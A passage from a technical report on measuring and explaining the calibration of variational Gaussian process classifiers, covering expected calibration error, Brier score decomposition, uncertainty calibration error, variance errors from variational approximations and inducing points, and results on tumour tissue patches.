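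A second diagram, plotting the share of tumours against the predicted probability of tumour, would be useful because errors on the two labels can cancel in a diagram of confidence. Suppose a classifier makes equally many predictions of each label at 90% confidence, and is right on 80% of its "tumour" labels and 100% of its "no tumour" labels. It is right 90% of the time overall, so its point on the confidence diagram lies exactly on the diagonal. The second diagram separates the two labels, with one point at 0.9 where 80% of cases are tumours and another at 0.1 where none are.

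### Expected calibration error and its bins

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. It depends heavily on the bins. Here is its value for the ten predictions, with equal numbers in each bin:

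| Bins | ECE, first confidences | ECE, second confidences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.314 |

With one bin, the first set looks perfectly calibrated. With one bin per prediction, it looks worse than the overconfident set, because each bin's accuracy is then either 0 or 1. ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence, which is 0.24 for the second set. Wenger and colleagues prove essentially this inequality.

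Ten predictions are an extreme case, but the problem persists with more. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin if there are too few bins, while too many bins leave few predictions in each. Chance differences between accuracy and confidence then inflate ECE, because it uses absolute values. For a perfectly calibrated classifier that is right about 80% of the time in every bin, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.04 with 1,000 test predictions in 15 equal bins, and about 0.004 with 100,000. A user can estimate this chance level by drawing artificial labels from the classifier's own probabilities and recomputing ECE a few hundred times. If the real ECE is no larger than most of these values, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

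In *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, written for people who build medical sensors, Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) add that most programs use bins of equal width. Confidences tend to cluster near 1, so a few bins determine the result. The guide describes two alternatives. Adaptive calibration error uses bins with equal numbers of predictions and covers the probability of every class. Smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a smooth curve. A smoothed ECE of 0.03 means that one could make the classifier perfectly calibrated by changing its probabilities by no more than 0.03 on average.

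Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, review results showing that binned estimates are biased and that no test of calibration works for every classifier without some assumption about smoothness. Without one, the true frequency of tumour could fluctuate so quickly with the stated probability that averaging over nearby predictions would hide the fluctuations. Their solution is to add a little random noise to the classifier's outputs before using them, which makes the relation between stated probability and true frequency smooth.

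### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two older measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log(probability given to the true label). The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability of tumour and y is 1 for tumour and 0 otherwise. Both are proper scores, which Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, defines as losses that a forecaster minimises by predicting the true distribution. For the Brier score this is easy to check. If a patch has a true tumour probability q, the expected score is

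(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q.

For the ten predictions, the Brier score is 0.180 with the first confidences and 0.258 with the second, and the negative log-likelihood is 0.53 with the first and 0.83 with the second. A classifier that gave every patch a probability of one half would get 0.25 and 0.69, so the overconfident set does worse than this uninformative classifier on both measures, even though its accuracy-rejection curve rises. The log-likelihood penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. The 4th prediction, which is wrong, adds 1.51 to the sum at a confidence of 0.78 and 3.12 at 0.956. This penalty has no upper limit, while a single prediction can add at most 1 to the sum of Brier scores.

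Neither measure is a pure test of calibration. To separate the parts of the Brier score, group the patches by their stated probability. If a group has stated probability p and observed tumour frequency o, its average score is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over the groups splits the Brier score into two terms:

- the calibration term, the average of (p − o)², which is zero if the stated probabilities match the frequencies;
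- the refinement term, the average of o(1 − o), which is small if the groups are nearly all tumour or nearly all not.

Suppose half of all patches show tumour. A classifier that always predicts a tumour probability of 0.5 has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.25. A second classifier predicts 0.9 for half the patches, 80% of which show tumour, and 0.1 for the other half, 20% of which do. Its calibration term is 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.16, so its Brier score is 0.17. Most people would prefer the second classifier, although it is worse calibrated.

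A strictly increasing change to the probabilities keeps the groups the same, so it changes only the calibration term and does not affect the refinement term. Refinement is the part of the Brier score that behaves like the accuracy-rejection curve. The two parts can also move in opposite directions during training. When Wenger and colleagues trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, its test error kept falling, but its ECE began to rise after 20 passes through the data.

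In practice, computing this split requires bins again, since few patches share exactly the same probability. It is simpler to fit an increasing function from stated to observed probabilities on separate labelled data and measure how far the Brier score falls on the test set. A large fall means the original probabilities were poorly calibrated. Such a correction typically barely changes the accuracy-rejection curve, as in the 2025 experiments with temperature scaling.

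### What it would mean for a variance to be calibrated

People often describe the predictive variance itself as calibrated. In regression, this means that if a model predicts blood pressure with a variance of 25, its squared errors on such predictions should average 25, a typical error of 5 mmHg. Harris and colleagues describe a test that sorts predictions into bins by variance and compares the root mean squared error in each bin with the square root of the average variance. If these are 6 and 5, the relative error is 0.2. Outliers distort the average relative error over the bins, and for a nearly calibrated model this average grows with the square root of the number of bins. For a Gaussian process, the test also covers only the sum of the latent variance and the noise variance, because measured values include both sources of variation.

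In classification, the label variance p(1 − p) has a similar test. Among patches with stated probability p and true frequency q, the squared difference between label and p averages

p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p)

so it equals the label variance if q = p. For the ten predictions, the average label variance is 0.190 with the first confidences, close to the squared error of 0.180. With the second it is 0.056, against a squared error of 0.258. But the test fails at p = 0.5, where the second term is zero whatever q is. If a classifier gives 0.5 to 100 patches that are all tumours, the squared error is exactly 0.25, as the label variance predicts. A reliability diagram of tumour probability would expose the mistake at once, so there is little reason to test p(1 − p) separately.

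The latent variance can't be tested this way, because nobody observes f. The probability of a single label depends on m and s² only through m/√(1 + s²). A patch with m = 1 and s² = 0 and a patch with m = 2 and s² = 3 therefore both have a tumour probability of Φ(1) = 0.84. If a classifier confuses the two, its stated probabilities are still right, and we can't detect the error from any number of patches with one label each. So even perfectly calibrated class probabilities don't show that the latent variances are correct.

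### Two labels for each input

Repeated labels can test one related quantity, the variance of the class probability. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with X-rays. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a bone needs a cast. All scans with this prediction may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, both cases produce half yes and half no. With two independent labels per scan, the ambiguous scans produce yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, while the clear ones produce only yes-yes and no-no.

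Ciosek and colleagues turn this into a definition. The variance is calibrated if, among all inputs to which the model gives mean probability p and variance v, the true probabilities have mean p and variance v. Two independent labels of the same input are then both positive with probability p² + v, which a user can estimate by counting.

For the earlier patch with m = 1 and s² = 3, p is 0.69 and the variance of the class probability is 0.112. If both numbers are calibrated, two independent readers should both find tumour in 59% of such patches and disagree on 20%. If the true variance were zero, they would both find tumour in 48% and disagree on 43%. A few hundred patches with two labels each would distinguish the two cases.

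Most data sets have one label per input, and some can't have more. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, a health outcome happens to each patient only once. A second pathologist can read a tissue patch, but the two readings must be independent given what the classifier receives. If the pathologists see details that the 512 numbers omit, they will agree more often than independent readings would, and the test will count the missing detail as uncertainty about f.

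Researchers who have repeated labels can find that the stated variances are poor. Ciosek and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on artificial data, deliberately using too few examples. The spread between the networks had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. Recalibration with 20,000 doubly labelled examples raised the correlation to 0.74.

In another simulation by Ciosek and colleagues, a clinic decides which borderline patients to send to a specialist panel. Some patients have a true probability of disease of about 0.5, and the panel does not help them. Others have a hidden subtype with a probability of 0.12 or 0.88, and for them the panel is worth far more than it costs. The raw variances correctly ranked the second group above the first, so a clinic that referred everyone with a positive expected gain chose well. But the variances were too small, so a clinic that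 required an expected gain of more than about 0.06 referred nobody from the second group, although the true gain was about 0.23.

### Uncertainty calibration error

In *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019) tried to test the calibration of uncertainty with ordinary single labels, for neural networks with Monte Carlo dropout. They measure uncertainty by the normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the predicted probabilities divided by its largest possible value. They call the uncertainty perfectly calibrated if predictions with a normalised entropy of 0.2 are wrong 20% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Like ECE, their uncertainty calibration error (UCE) is an average over bins, in this case of the gap between error rate and normalised entropy.

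With two classes, a classifier whose probabilities are correct does not meet this definition:

| Confidence | Error rate if calibrated | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A classifier that always predicts a probability of 0.5 when the classes are equally common has an ECE of 0 and a UCE of 0.5. To reach a UCE of 0, a two-class classifier would have to be wrong on 72% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) suggests that, for two classes, a line with a slope of 0.5 indicates perfect calibration. That line is correct at 50% confidence but not between 50% and 100%. At 80% confidence, it gives an error rate of 36% instead of the correct 20%.

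In their follow-up, *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) accept that entropy has no natural reason to equal the error rate, whereas confidence should equal accuracy. They argue that a prediction with lower uncertainty should still be less likely to be wrong. This is true of any useful uncertainty score, but it concerns ranking, not calibration.

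Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, tested UCE on predictions that were calibrated by design. They drew random probability vectors for 3 or 10 classes and drew each "true" label from its own vector. As the number of samples grew from ten thousand to ten million, ECE fell towards zero but UCE levelled off above it. They propose replacing UCE with the variation calibration error, which compares two entropies in each bin. One is computed from the average predicted probabilities of the first choice, the second choice and so on, and the other from how often each of these choices was the true class. This error did fall towards zero in the same test. Harris and colleagues also prefer it, but Thompson co-wrote the guide, so the two opinions are not independent.

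This fault in the UCE can change conclusions about Gaussian processes. Andrianomena (2022), in *Probabilistic learning for pulsar classification*, compared two variational models on 398 test cases: a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one process into another, and a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. The first had a UCE of 12.7% and the second 4.9%, so Andrianomena concluded that the second was better calibrated. But the second was also more confident, with a median entropy of 0.046 against 0.114. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have a UCE of about 9% if it made all its predictions at the first model's median entropy, and about 4% at the second's. Most of the difference in UCE could therefore come from confidence alone.

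### A nearly straight rejection plot

Laves and colleagues also used rejection as evidence of good calibration in their 2019 paper. They set a limit on the normalised entropy, rejected every prediction above it and plotted the error rate of the rest as they lowered the limit. The error fell both with and without temperature scaling. With scaling, it fell almost linearly for limits below 0.8, which they say allows robust rejection.

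The falling error shows that entropy ranks errors usefully, as it did before scaling. The straighter line has some practical value because equal steps in the limit give roughly equal steps in the error rate, so a user can guess the effect of an untried limit.

A straight line is weak evidence of calibration. The horizontal axis is the entropy limit, not the rejection rate, so changing the temperature moves predictions along the axis and changes the line's shape even if their order stays the same. But a straight line can have the wrong slope. If entropies are spread evenly and the error rate at each entropy is half of what it should be, the line is just as straight. The plot would test calibration if it also showed the average predicted chance of error among the kept predictions.

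Their ECE figures are better evidence that scaling worked. For a 101-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ECE fell from 24.6% to 1.9%, and UCE fell from 30.3% to 2.4%. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 8.4% to 0.5%, but UCE fell only from 7.6% to 5.3%. A floor like the one Thompson and Desai found probably explains why UCE stayed so high.

### When poor calibration does spoil rejection

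Calibration matters even if the only goal is to reject uncertain predictions, partly because it gives thresholds a meaning. Suppose a hospital keeps predictions with at least 80% confidence. With the first set of confidences for the ten patches, it keeps three, all of them right. With the second set, it keeps all ten, three of them wrong. The hospital can use a curve from labelled data to correct the threshold, but it can choose one from costs alone, as Chow's rule requires, only if the classifier is calibrated.

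Poor calibration can also worsen the ranking of predictions if the distortion differs between classes, as with the earlier classifier that was overconfident only about tumours. The invariance argument then does not apply, and rejection can lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes 100 "tumour" predictions at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 "no tumour" predictions at 85% confidence, of which 85 are right. A hospital that rejects the less confident half keeps the "tumour" predictions, and accuracy falls from 77.5% to 70%. If it first recalibrates each label separately, it keeps the "no tumour" predictions, and accuracy rises to 85%.

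Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, argue that something similar happens in medicine. They trained classifiers to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays, and measured AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Their main model, which combines both kinds of data, had an average AUROC of 0.739 on all patients. When they rejected uncertain predictions and averaged over the rejection thresholds, it was 0.705. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which about 8% of patients had, AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560.

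The average ECE for this model was only 2.1%, but when Lechuga López and colleagues computed the error separately for patients with and without each condition, it averaged 49% for those who had the condition and 9% for those who did not. For conditions with a larger error among the patients who had them, performance under rejection was also lower and less stable. This association was statistically significant and held for three model designs.

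The separate figures are hard to interpret, however, because the researchers grouped patients by their true label. Suppose 6% of patients have a condition and a classifier gives everyone a probability of 6%. It is perfectly calibrated, and it labels everyone "absent" with 94% confidence. It is always wrong about the patients who have the condition, so its calibration error is 94% for them and 6% for the others. For the rarest condition in the study, with a prevalence of 6.3% in the training data, the reported errors were 92% and 6% and the ordinary ECE was 0.7%, which is close to what this classifier would get.

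So the association may be largely due to rarity. When a condition is rare, the predictions nearest to 50% mostly belong to the patients most likely to have it. Rejection removes these patients first, so the AUROC for the rest depends on a few cases with low scores. This would happen even with a perfectly calibrated classifier.

Attempts to fix the calibration don't settle the question. Temperature scaling left the average AUROC under rejection at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training reduced the error among patients who had them and raised the AUROC under rejection to 0.764, but the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely significant for any one of them. The ordinary ECE more than doubled, to 4.9%. A better test of the theory would be to group patients by predicted probability, separately for each predicted label, and check whether rejection failed for the conditions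 with the largest gaps in the resulting diagrams.

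## Why a variational approximation can misstate the variance

The latent variance of a variational Gaussian process classifier can be too small or too large. The fitting criterion favours narrow distributions, which makes the variance too small. Too few inducing points usually make it too large. Using a single best value for each kernel parameter leaves out the uncertainty about those parameters, and a neural network in front of the kernel can give an unfamiliar input the variance of a familiar one. The remedies differ, so a user with a badly calibrated classifier needs to know which cause is responsible.

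### Why the fitting criterion favours narrow distributions

Variational inference selects, from a chosen family, the distribution q with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence to the posterior p. This divergence is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. If q puts probability where p has almost none, the ratio is huge there and the average rises steeply. If q leaves out a region where p has plenty, the average hardly changes, because few draws from q land there. The best q therefore tends to be narrower than the posterior and can understate its variance.

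Suppose the posterior for f at two neighbouring patches is normal, with a variance of 1 for each value and a correlation of 0.9. We approximate it with two independent normal distributions that have the correct means and a variance of v each. The divergence is then

v/0.19 − ln v − 1.83

which is smallest at v = 0.19. The approximation reports a variance of 0.19 for each patch instead of 1. At v = 0.19 the divergence is 0.83, while at the correct variance of 1 it is 3.43.

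The number 0.19 is 1 − 0.9², the variance that f would have at one patch if we knew its value at the other. An independent fit with the correct variances would often produce pairs in which one value is 1 above its mean and the other is 1 below. Under the posterior, such a pair is about 13,000 times less likely than one in which both values are 1 above. An independent fit can avoid these unlikely pairs only by shrinking both variances.

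If we instead measured the divergence from p to q, the best v would be 1. But that requires averages over the posterior, which we can't compute directly. Expectation propagation, an alternative method, avoids this problem by matching the mean and variance of f at one training patch at a time.

Ignoring correlations matters for Gaussian processes because the kernel makes neighbouring values of f strongly correlated. Nickisch and Rasmussen tested an approximation that treats the values of f as independent, and found that its means and variances were both too small when the kernel correlated the training points. It did well only when the lengthscale was so short that the points were nearly uncorrelated.

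### What a full covariance matrix repairs

A normal distribution with a full covariance matrix can reproduce the correlation, and in the two-patch example it matches the posterior exactly. The scalable classifier from 2014 avoids this loss because it has a full matrix S for the values of f at the inducing points. Restricting S to a diagonal matrix to save computing time brings back at least part of the loss.

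Without inducing points, the best covariance matrix for f at the N training patches has a simple form:

V = (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹

K is the matrix of kernel values, and W is a diagonal matrix with one entry for each label. W is diagonal because each label depends on f only at its own patch, so all the correlations come from K. The fit therefore needs only 2N free numbers, one for the mean and one for W at each patch. For the 767 training images of handwritten digits that Nickisch and Rasmussen used, that is 1,534 instead of 295,295.

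Each entry of W is the curvature of −log Φ(yf) at that patch, averaged over q. For the probit link, this curvature is 0.64 at f = 0. At f = 2 it is 0.11 if the label is "tumour" and 0.89 if the label is "no tumour". For an isolated patch with a prior variance of 1, an entry of 0.64 reduces the variance to 0.61, but an entry of 0.11 reduces it only to 0.90. Labels near the boundary between the classes therefore shrink the variance much more than labels the model already expected.

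### What skewness still costs

The true posterior is skewed, and no normal distribution can match that. The simplest case is a model with an amplitude of 9 and one training patch, which shows tumour. The table gives the distribution of f at that patch, and the probability of tumour for a new patch with identical features:

| Method | Latent mean | Latent variance | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
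| Exact posterior | 2.27 | 3.84 | 0.86 |
| Expectation propagation | 2.27 | 3.84 | 0.85 |
| Variational | 2.25 | 3.16 | 0.87 |
| Laplace | 1.42 | 2.78 | 0.77 |

A symmetric curve wide enough to cover the posterior's long right tail would also extend far to the left, where the label "tumour" would be unlikely, and the divergence penalises that heavily. The variational fit therefore leaves part of the right tail uncovered, which makes its variance 18% too small. This changes the class probability by only about one percentage point.

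Laplace's approximation centres on the peak of the posterior. Here the posterior is skewed and its peak lies well to the left of its mean, so the approximation understates the probability of tumour. Expectation propagation gets the mean and variance exactly right here because there is only one label, but its probability of tumour is still slightly off because the approximate distribution has the wrong shape.

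Nickisch and Rasmussen found the same pattern on real data. They compared each method with long sampling runs from the exact posterior, using images of the digits 3 and 5 and a kernel that made the posterior strongly skewed. Expectation propagation agreed almost perfectly with the samples. The variational fit's variances were slightly too small and its means slightly too large, so its predictions were a little too confident. Laplace's approximation had means far too close to zero, and its predictions were much too cautious.

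They also tested an older variational method that puts a separate lower bound on the likelihood of each label. It had the same faults as the full variational fit, but much worse, and its predictions were strongly overconfident. Papers call both methods variational, so readers should check which one a warning about "variational" Gaussian process classifiers concerns. The sparse classifier in this report's running case belongs with the full variational fit, whose faults are milder.

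Nickisch and Rasmussen measured how many bits of information the predictions carried about the test labels across six data sets, two link functions and eight kernels. When each method used its best kernel parameters, neither expectation propagation nor the variational fit ever scored below the average of the seven methods compared, while Laplace's approximation did in 31 of 96 trials.

The error from skewness depends on the amplitude. When the amplitude is small, which suits data with a lot of label noise, the posterior is nearly normal and the methods give nearly the same results. When it is large, the link function acts almost like a step, and the posterior is close to a bell curve with one side cut off.

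### Variance that the inducing points cannot remove

Inducing points are a separate source of error. Recall that the latent variance at a new patch x* is

s² = k(x*, x*) − aᵀK_M a + aᵀS a

where a holds the interpolation weights. The first two terms give the variance that would remain if we knew f exactly at every inducing point. They depend on the kernel and the positions of the points, and not on any label.

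With one inducing point, a prior variance of 1 and S = 0.1, a patch whose correlation with the inducing point is 0.8 has a variance of

1 − 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.424

The approximate variance of 0.424 stays the same however many training patches lie beside the new one, unless they also change S or move the inducing point. Even if S fell to zero, the variance would still be 0.36. Suppose 100 training patches have nearly the same features as the new patch, and 84 of them show tumour. The exact posterior would have a latent mean close to 1 and a variance of about 0.02, which gives a tumour probability of about 0.84. With the same mean, the approximate variance of 0.424 gives a probability of 0.80.

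The error does not always go in this direction. One example is regression, where the formulas are exact, with one noisy measurement of f at an input x₁. The noise variance is 0.1, and there is one inducing point, z, where f(z) has a correlation of 0.8 with f(x₁).

| Input | Exact variance | Sparse variational variance |
|---|---|---|
| Training input x₁ | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Inducing point z | 0.42 | 0.14 |

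The approximation treats the measurement as 0.8 times f(z) plus noise, and leaves out the part of f(x₁) that is unrelated to f(z). Its variance is therefore too large at x₁ and too small at z. Both errors disappear if z is placed at x₁.

With one kind of inducing variable, the sparse approximation can overstate the variance but never understate it. *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression with a Brownian motion prior* (Travis and Ray, 2023) studies inducing variables that are weighted sums of f at all the training inputs, with weights taken from the eigenvectors of K that have the largest eigenvalues. The exact variance is the prior variance minus one non-negative term for every eigenvector. The sparse approximation subtracts only some of these terms.

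In practice the optimiser moves the inducing points, which limits the error in the variance. A large leftover variance at a training patch lowers the fit term of the bound, so moving an inducing point closer raises the bound. In *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes*, Hensman, Matthews and colleagues (2015) compared optimised positions with positions chosen by clustering the inputs, on a data set with 18 input coordinates and 1,000 training examples. The optimised positions gave clearly better probabilities on test data.

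They also fitted a classifier of handwritten digits with 500 inducing points. Some inducing points that began as typical sixes ended up looking like fours or fives, or like unusual sixes. The 2014 study had found a similar drift towards the boundary between two classes. The variance is therefore probably most overstated for typical cases deep inside a class. The latent mean is large there, so an error in the variance has little effect on the class probability, but it can still greatly distort a ranking by latent variance.

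The tissue classifier has one inducing point for every 512 training patches. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly f varies. A simple check is to double the number of inducing points and see whether the variances fall.

### Kernel parameters fixed at single best values

Training usually picks the amplitude and lengthscales that maximise the variational bound. The classifier then makes predictions as if those values were known for certain. A fuller treatment averages over all the values that fit the data reasonably well. By the law of total variance, the latent variance is then

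average of s² over the kernel settings + variance of m over the kernel settings

A single setting always leaves out the second term.

Suppose two lengthscales fit the training data equally well. For a new patch, the short one gives m = 0.5 and s² = 3, and the long one gives m = 2 and s² = 1. Averaging over both gives a total variance of 2.56, which is the average s² of 2 plus 0.56 for the variance of the two means. The probability of tumour is 0.60 with the short lengthscale, 0.92 with the long one and 0.76 on average. If the optimiser selects the long lengthscale, the classifier gives a variance of 1 and a probability of 0.92. If it selects the short one, the variance is 3, which is larger than 2.56. Fixing the parameters therefore tends to understate the variance, but it can overstate it for some patches.

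Filippone and Girolami compared two classifiers, one that averaged over kernel parameters by sampling and one that optimised them, on five small public data sets with 40 training sets of each size. Averaging gave a larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is evidence of better ranking but not of better calibration. They report that averaging helps most when the training set is small.

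Hensman and colleagues kept the inducing points but sampled both the kernel parameters and the values of f at those points. This removes the errors from both skewness and fixed parameters. On the data set with 18 coordinates, sampling consistently improved the test log-likelihood once there were enough inducing points. The gain was larger when each coordinate had its own lengthscale, and Hensman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the lengthscales was the reason. On the handwritten digits, sampling did not raise the accuracy of 98.04%, but it improved the average test log-likelihood from −0.068 to −0.064.

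That gain is small, as one would expect, because with 60,000 training images only a narrow range of kernel parameters fits well, and averaging over it changes little. The error should be larger with a few hundred examples, or with hundreds of separate lengthscales.

Maximising the bound also biases the choice of kernel parameters. The bound lies below log p(y) by exactly the divergence between q and the posterior, which is larger when the posterior is more skewed. Maximising it can therefore select a kernel because it makes the posterior easier to approximate, even if another kernel fits the data better. Since skewness grows with the amplitude, the bias is probably towards amplitudes that are too small. Nickisch and Rasmussen found that the kernel parameters with the highest bound did not give the most informative predictions, and they advise caution about choosing parameters this way.

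Sometimes the labels hardly determine the amplitude. Above a certain amplitude, the link function acts as a step and only the sign of f matters, so increasing the amplitude further barely changes the predictions. For example, a patch with m = 5 and s² = 24 has a tumour probability of 0.84. Multiplying f by √10 everywhere gives m = 15.8 and s² = 240, but the probability only rises to 0.85. Two classifiers can therefore fit the same data about equally well and have latent variances that differ by a factor of ten.

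### A neural network in front of the kernel

Kernels such as the one in the tissue classifier measure distance between inputs, but distance between raw images is nearly meaningless. Many classifiers therefore use a deep kernel, which passes each input through a neural network g and applies a kernel k to the network's outputs. The prior covariance between two inputs x and x′ is then k(g(x), g(x′)), so the latent variance is large only for inputs whose outputs are far from those of the training data.

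When the network and the Gaussian process are trained together, maximizing the bound pushes the network to separate the classes, but not to preserve differences between inputs that don't help with this. The network may therefore map an unfamiliar input to the same place as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse.

Suppose all the training patches have the same stain colour, and the network learns to ignore colour. If the kernel worked on the original features, a patch with a new colour might be five lengthscales from the nearest inducing point, and its variance would be close to the amplitude of 1. In the network's output features, the same patch might be a tenth of a lengthscale away. With S = 0.1 its variance would then be 0.11, about the same as for an ordinary training patch. This low variance is correct if colour really is irrelevant. But if the new stain also changes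 how tumour cells look, the classifier may be wrong and still have low variance.

The error is in the same direction as the one from fixed kernel parameters, and is partly the same error on a larger scale. The network's weights, often millions of them, are kernel parameters, and training gives each one a single value. But collapse can occur even if the posterior for f is exact, because the network discards the information before the Gaussian process receives its input. More inducing points or a better approximation won't recover it.

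A common remedy is to limit the factor by which the network can shrink or stretch distances. This keeps distant inputs apart, but it also makes the kernel respond to differences that are irrelevant to the label.

The tissue classifier is partly protected, because Phikon learned its features before anyone fitted the Gaussian process to tumour labels. That earlier training did not favour discarding everything unrelated to breast cancer. Still, two patches with the same features get the same variance, however else they differ.

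### Coverage theorems for sparse regression

Statisticians have studied how far to trust the variances of sparse variational Gaussian processes, but mostly for regression with normal noise. The exact posterior is then normal, and so not skewed, and only the inducing variables introduce an approximation error. Statisticians usually study coverage, which is how often a 95% credible interval would contain the truth if we drew new data many times from the same true function and recomputed the interval each time.

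Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten (2022), in *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*, study when a credible set for a whole function contains the truth. Their credible set is a ball around the posterior mean that contains, for example, 95% of the variational posterior. The prior smooths the posterior mean, and the bias measures how far this moves it from the truth on average. The spread of the posterior sets the radius of the ball. The ball contains the truth when the spread is larger than the bias and misses it when the bias is larger.

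Using fewer inducing variables increases both the bias and the spread. If the true function is at least as smooth as the prior expects, the spread stays large enough to cover the bias, and a slightly enlarged credible ball contains the true function with probability approaching 1 as the data grow. This holds for any number of inducing variables. If the prior is smoother than the truth, coverage falls to zero for some true functions, and enlarging the ball by any fixed factor doesn't prevent this. The exact posterior fails in the same way.

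Too few inducing variables do have a price, because the ball becomes needlessly large and the posterior mean converges too slowly. Nieman and colleagues prove that the number must grow at least as fast as

n^(d/(d + 2β))

for n data points, d input dimensions and a true function of smoothness β. In their simulation, with 2,500 points, one dimension and β = 0.5, this is 50. Bands from 30 inducing variables were much too wide, and bands from 60 were close to the exact ones for most of the methods they tried. Both contained the true function. With ten dimensions the formula gives about 1,200, or half the data. High-dimensional inputs often vary in only a few directions, so the figure for real data can be much lower than the number of coordinates suggests.

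Travis and Ray study intervals for f at a single input, which is closer to what a user needs. Their theorems cover one-dimensional inputs and a prior based on Brownian motion, a very rough random path. If the truth is smoother than the prior, the coverage of a 95% interval settles between 95% and 100%, so the intervals are somewhat too wide. If the truth is rougher, coverage can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee needs many more inducing variables than the formula above. With 500 data points, a prior of smoothness 0.5 and a truth of smoothness 1, the theory requires well above 106. Travis and Ray also show that coverage can be good even if the approximation never converges to the exact posterior.

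These results are reassuring about inducing points, but they don't show that a classifier's variance is accurate. A classifier also has the error from skewness, which makes the variance smaller, and the two errors are not guaranteed to cancel. The theorems also assume a fixed prior, so they leave out uncertainty about its parameters.

### Matching the posterior and matching the data

All the errors except feature collapse are differences between the variational answer and the answer a full Bayesian calculation would give with the same model. Removing those differences would not guarantee calibration.

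An exact posterior is calibrated if the model is true. Suppose f is drawn from the prior and each patch is then labelled tumour with probability Φ(f). Over many such draws, 70% of the patches to which the exact posterior gives a 70% probability of tumour will show tumour. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. But real tissue is not generated by a Gaussian process, and the kernel is often chosen for convenience, so even the exact posterior may be miscalibrated in practice.

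Suppose a kernel's lengthscale is so long that the model treats f as nearly constant over two groups of patches. In group A, 950 of 1,000 training patches show tumour, and in group B, 6 of 20 do. The exact posterior pools the groups and gives new patches in both a probability of about 94%, with a latent variance of about 0.004. The true frequency in group B is near 30%. Although the calculation has no approximation error, the classifier is badly overconfident about group B because the model is wrong.

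A less accurate approximation to the posterior can also give better predictions. On the images of 3s and 5s, expectation propagation was closer to the exact posterior than the variational fit. Yet at the best kernel parameters, the variational fit's predictions were slightly more informative, by about 0.01 bits per image.

A user can separate the two kinds of error by running a sampling method on the same model and testing the sampled and variational probabilities on held-out labels. If only the variational probabilities are miscalibrated, the approximation is the cause, and more inducing points or a full covariance matrix may help. If both are miscalibrated in the same way, a better approximation won't fix the problem, and the user has to change the kernel or the features, or recalibrate on labelled data.

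Exact sampling is slow, so this check usually has to be run on a subset of the data. In a model of where pine saplings grow, on a grid of 1,024 cells, Hensman and colleagues needed 554 seconds for each effectively independent sample from the exact posterior. Sampling with 225 inducing points took 3.4 seconds and gave closely matching results. It is therefore a practical substitute, though it can't reveal errors caused by the inducing points.

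## What experiments show about variational Gaussian process classifiers

On data that resemble the training set, variational Gaussian process classifiers usually give class probabilities close to the observed frequencies. Fewer experiments have used data from a new source, and in the most detailed one the probabilities were far off. Most researchers measured only calibration, and very few tested rejecting uncertain predictions, so there is little direct evidence on whether the latent variance ranks errors well.

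### Tumour patches from an unseen hospital

Zheng and colleagues fitted a variational classifier and a sampled one to the same 512 numbers per patch. For the variational classifier, they optimised the 512 inducing points, the kernel's parameters and the variational distribution together over 50 passes through the data. For the sampled one, they drew 1,000 functions from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves between draws. They made this feasible by approximating the kernel matrix using 200 training patches. On PCam, the variational fit took about 5 minutes and the whole sampled method took about 22, including about 20 for sampling. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds.

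| Measure | PCam, variational | PCam, sampled | New hospital, variational | New hospital, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.087 | 0.049 | 0.173 | 0.021 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| Tumour patches missed | 17.7% | 13.7% | 30.4% | 3.1% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.323 | 0.183 |
| Brier score | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.024 |
| Class AUROC | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

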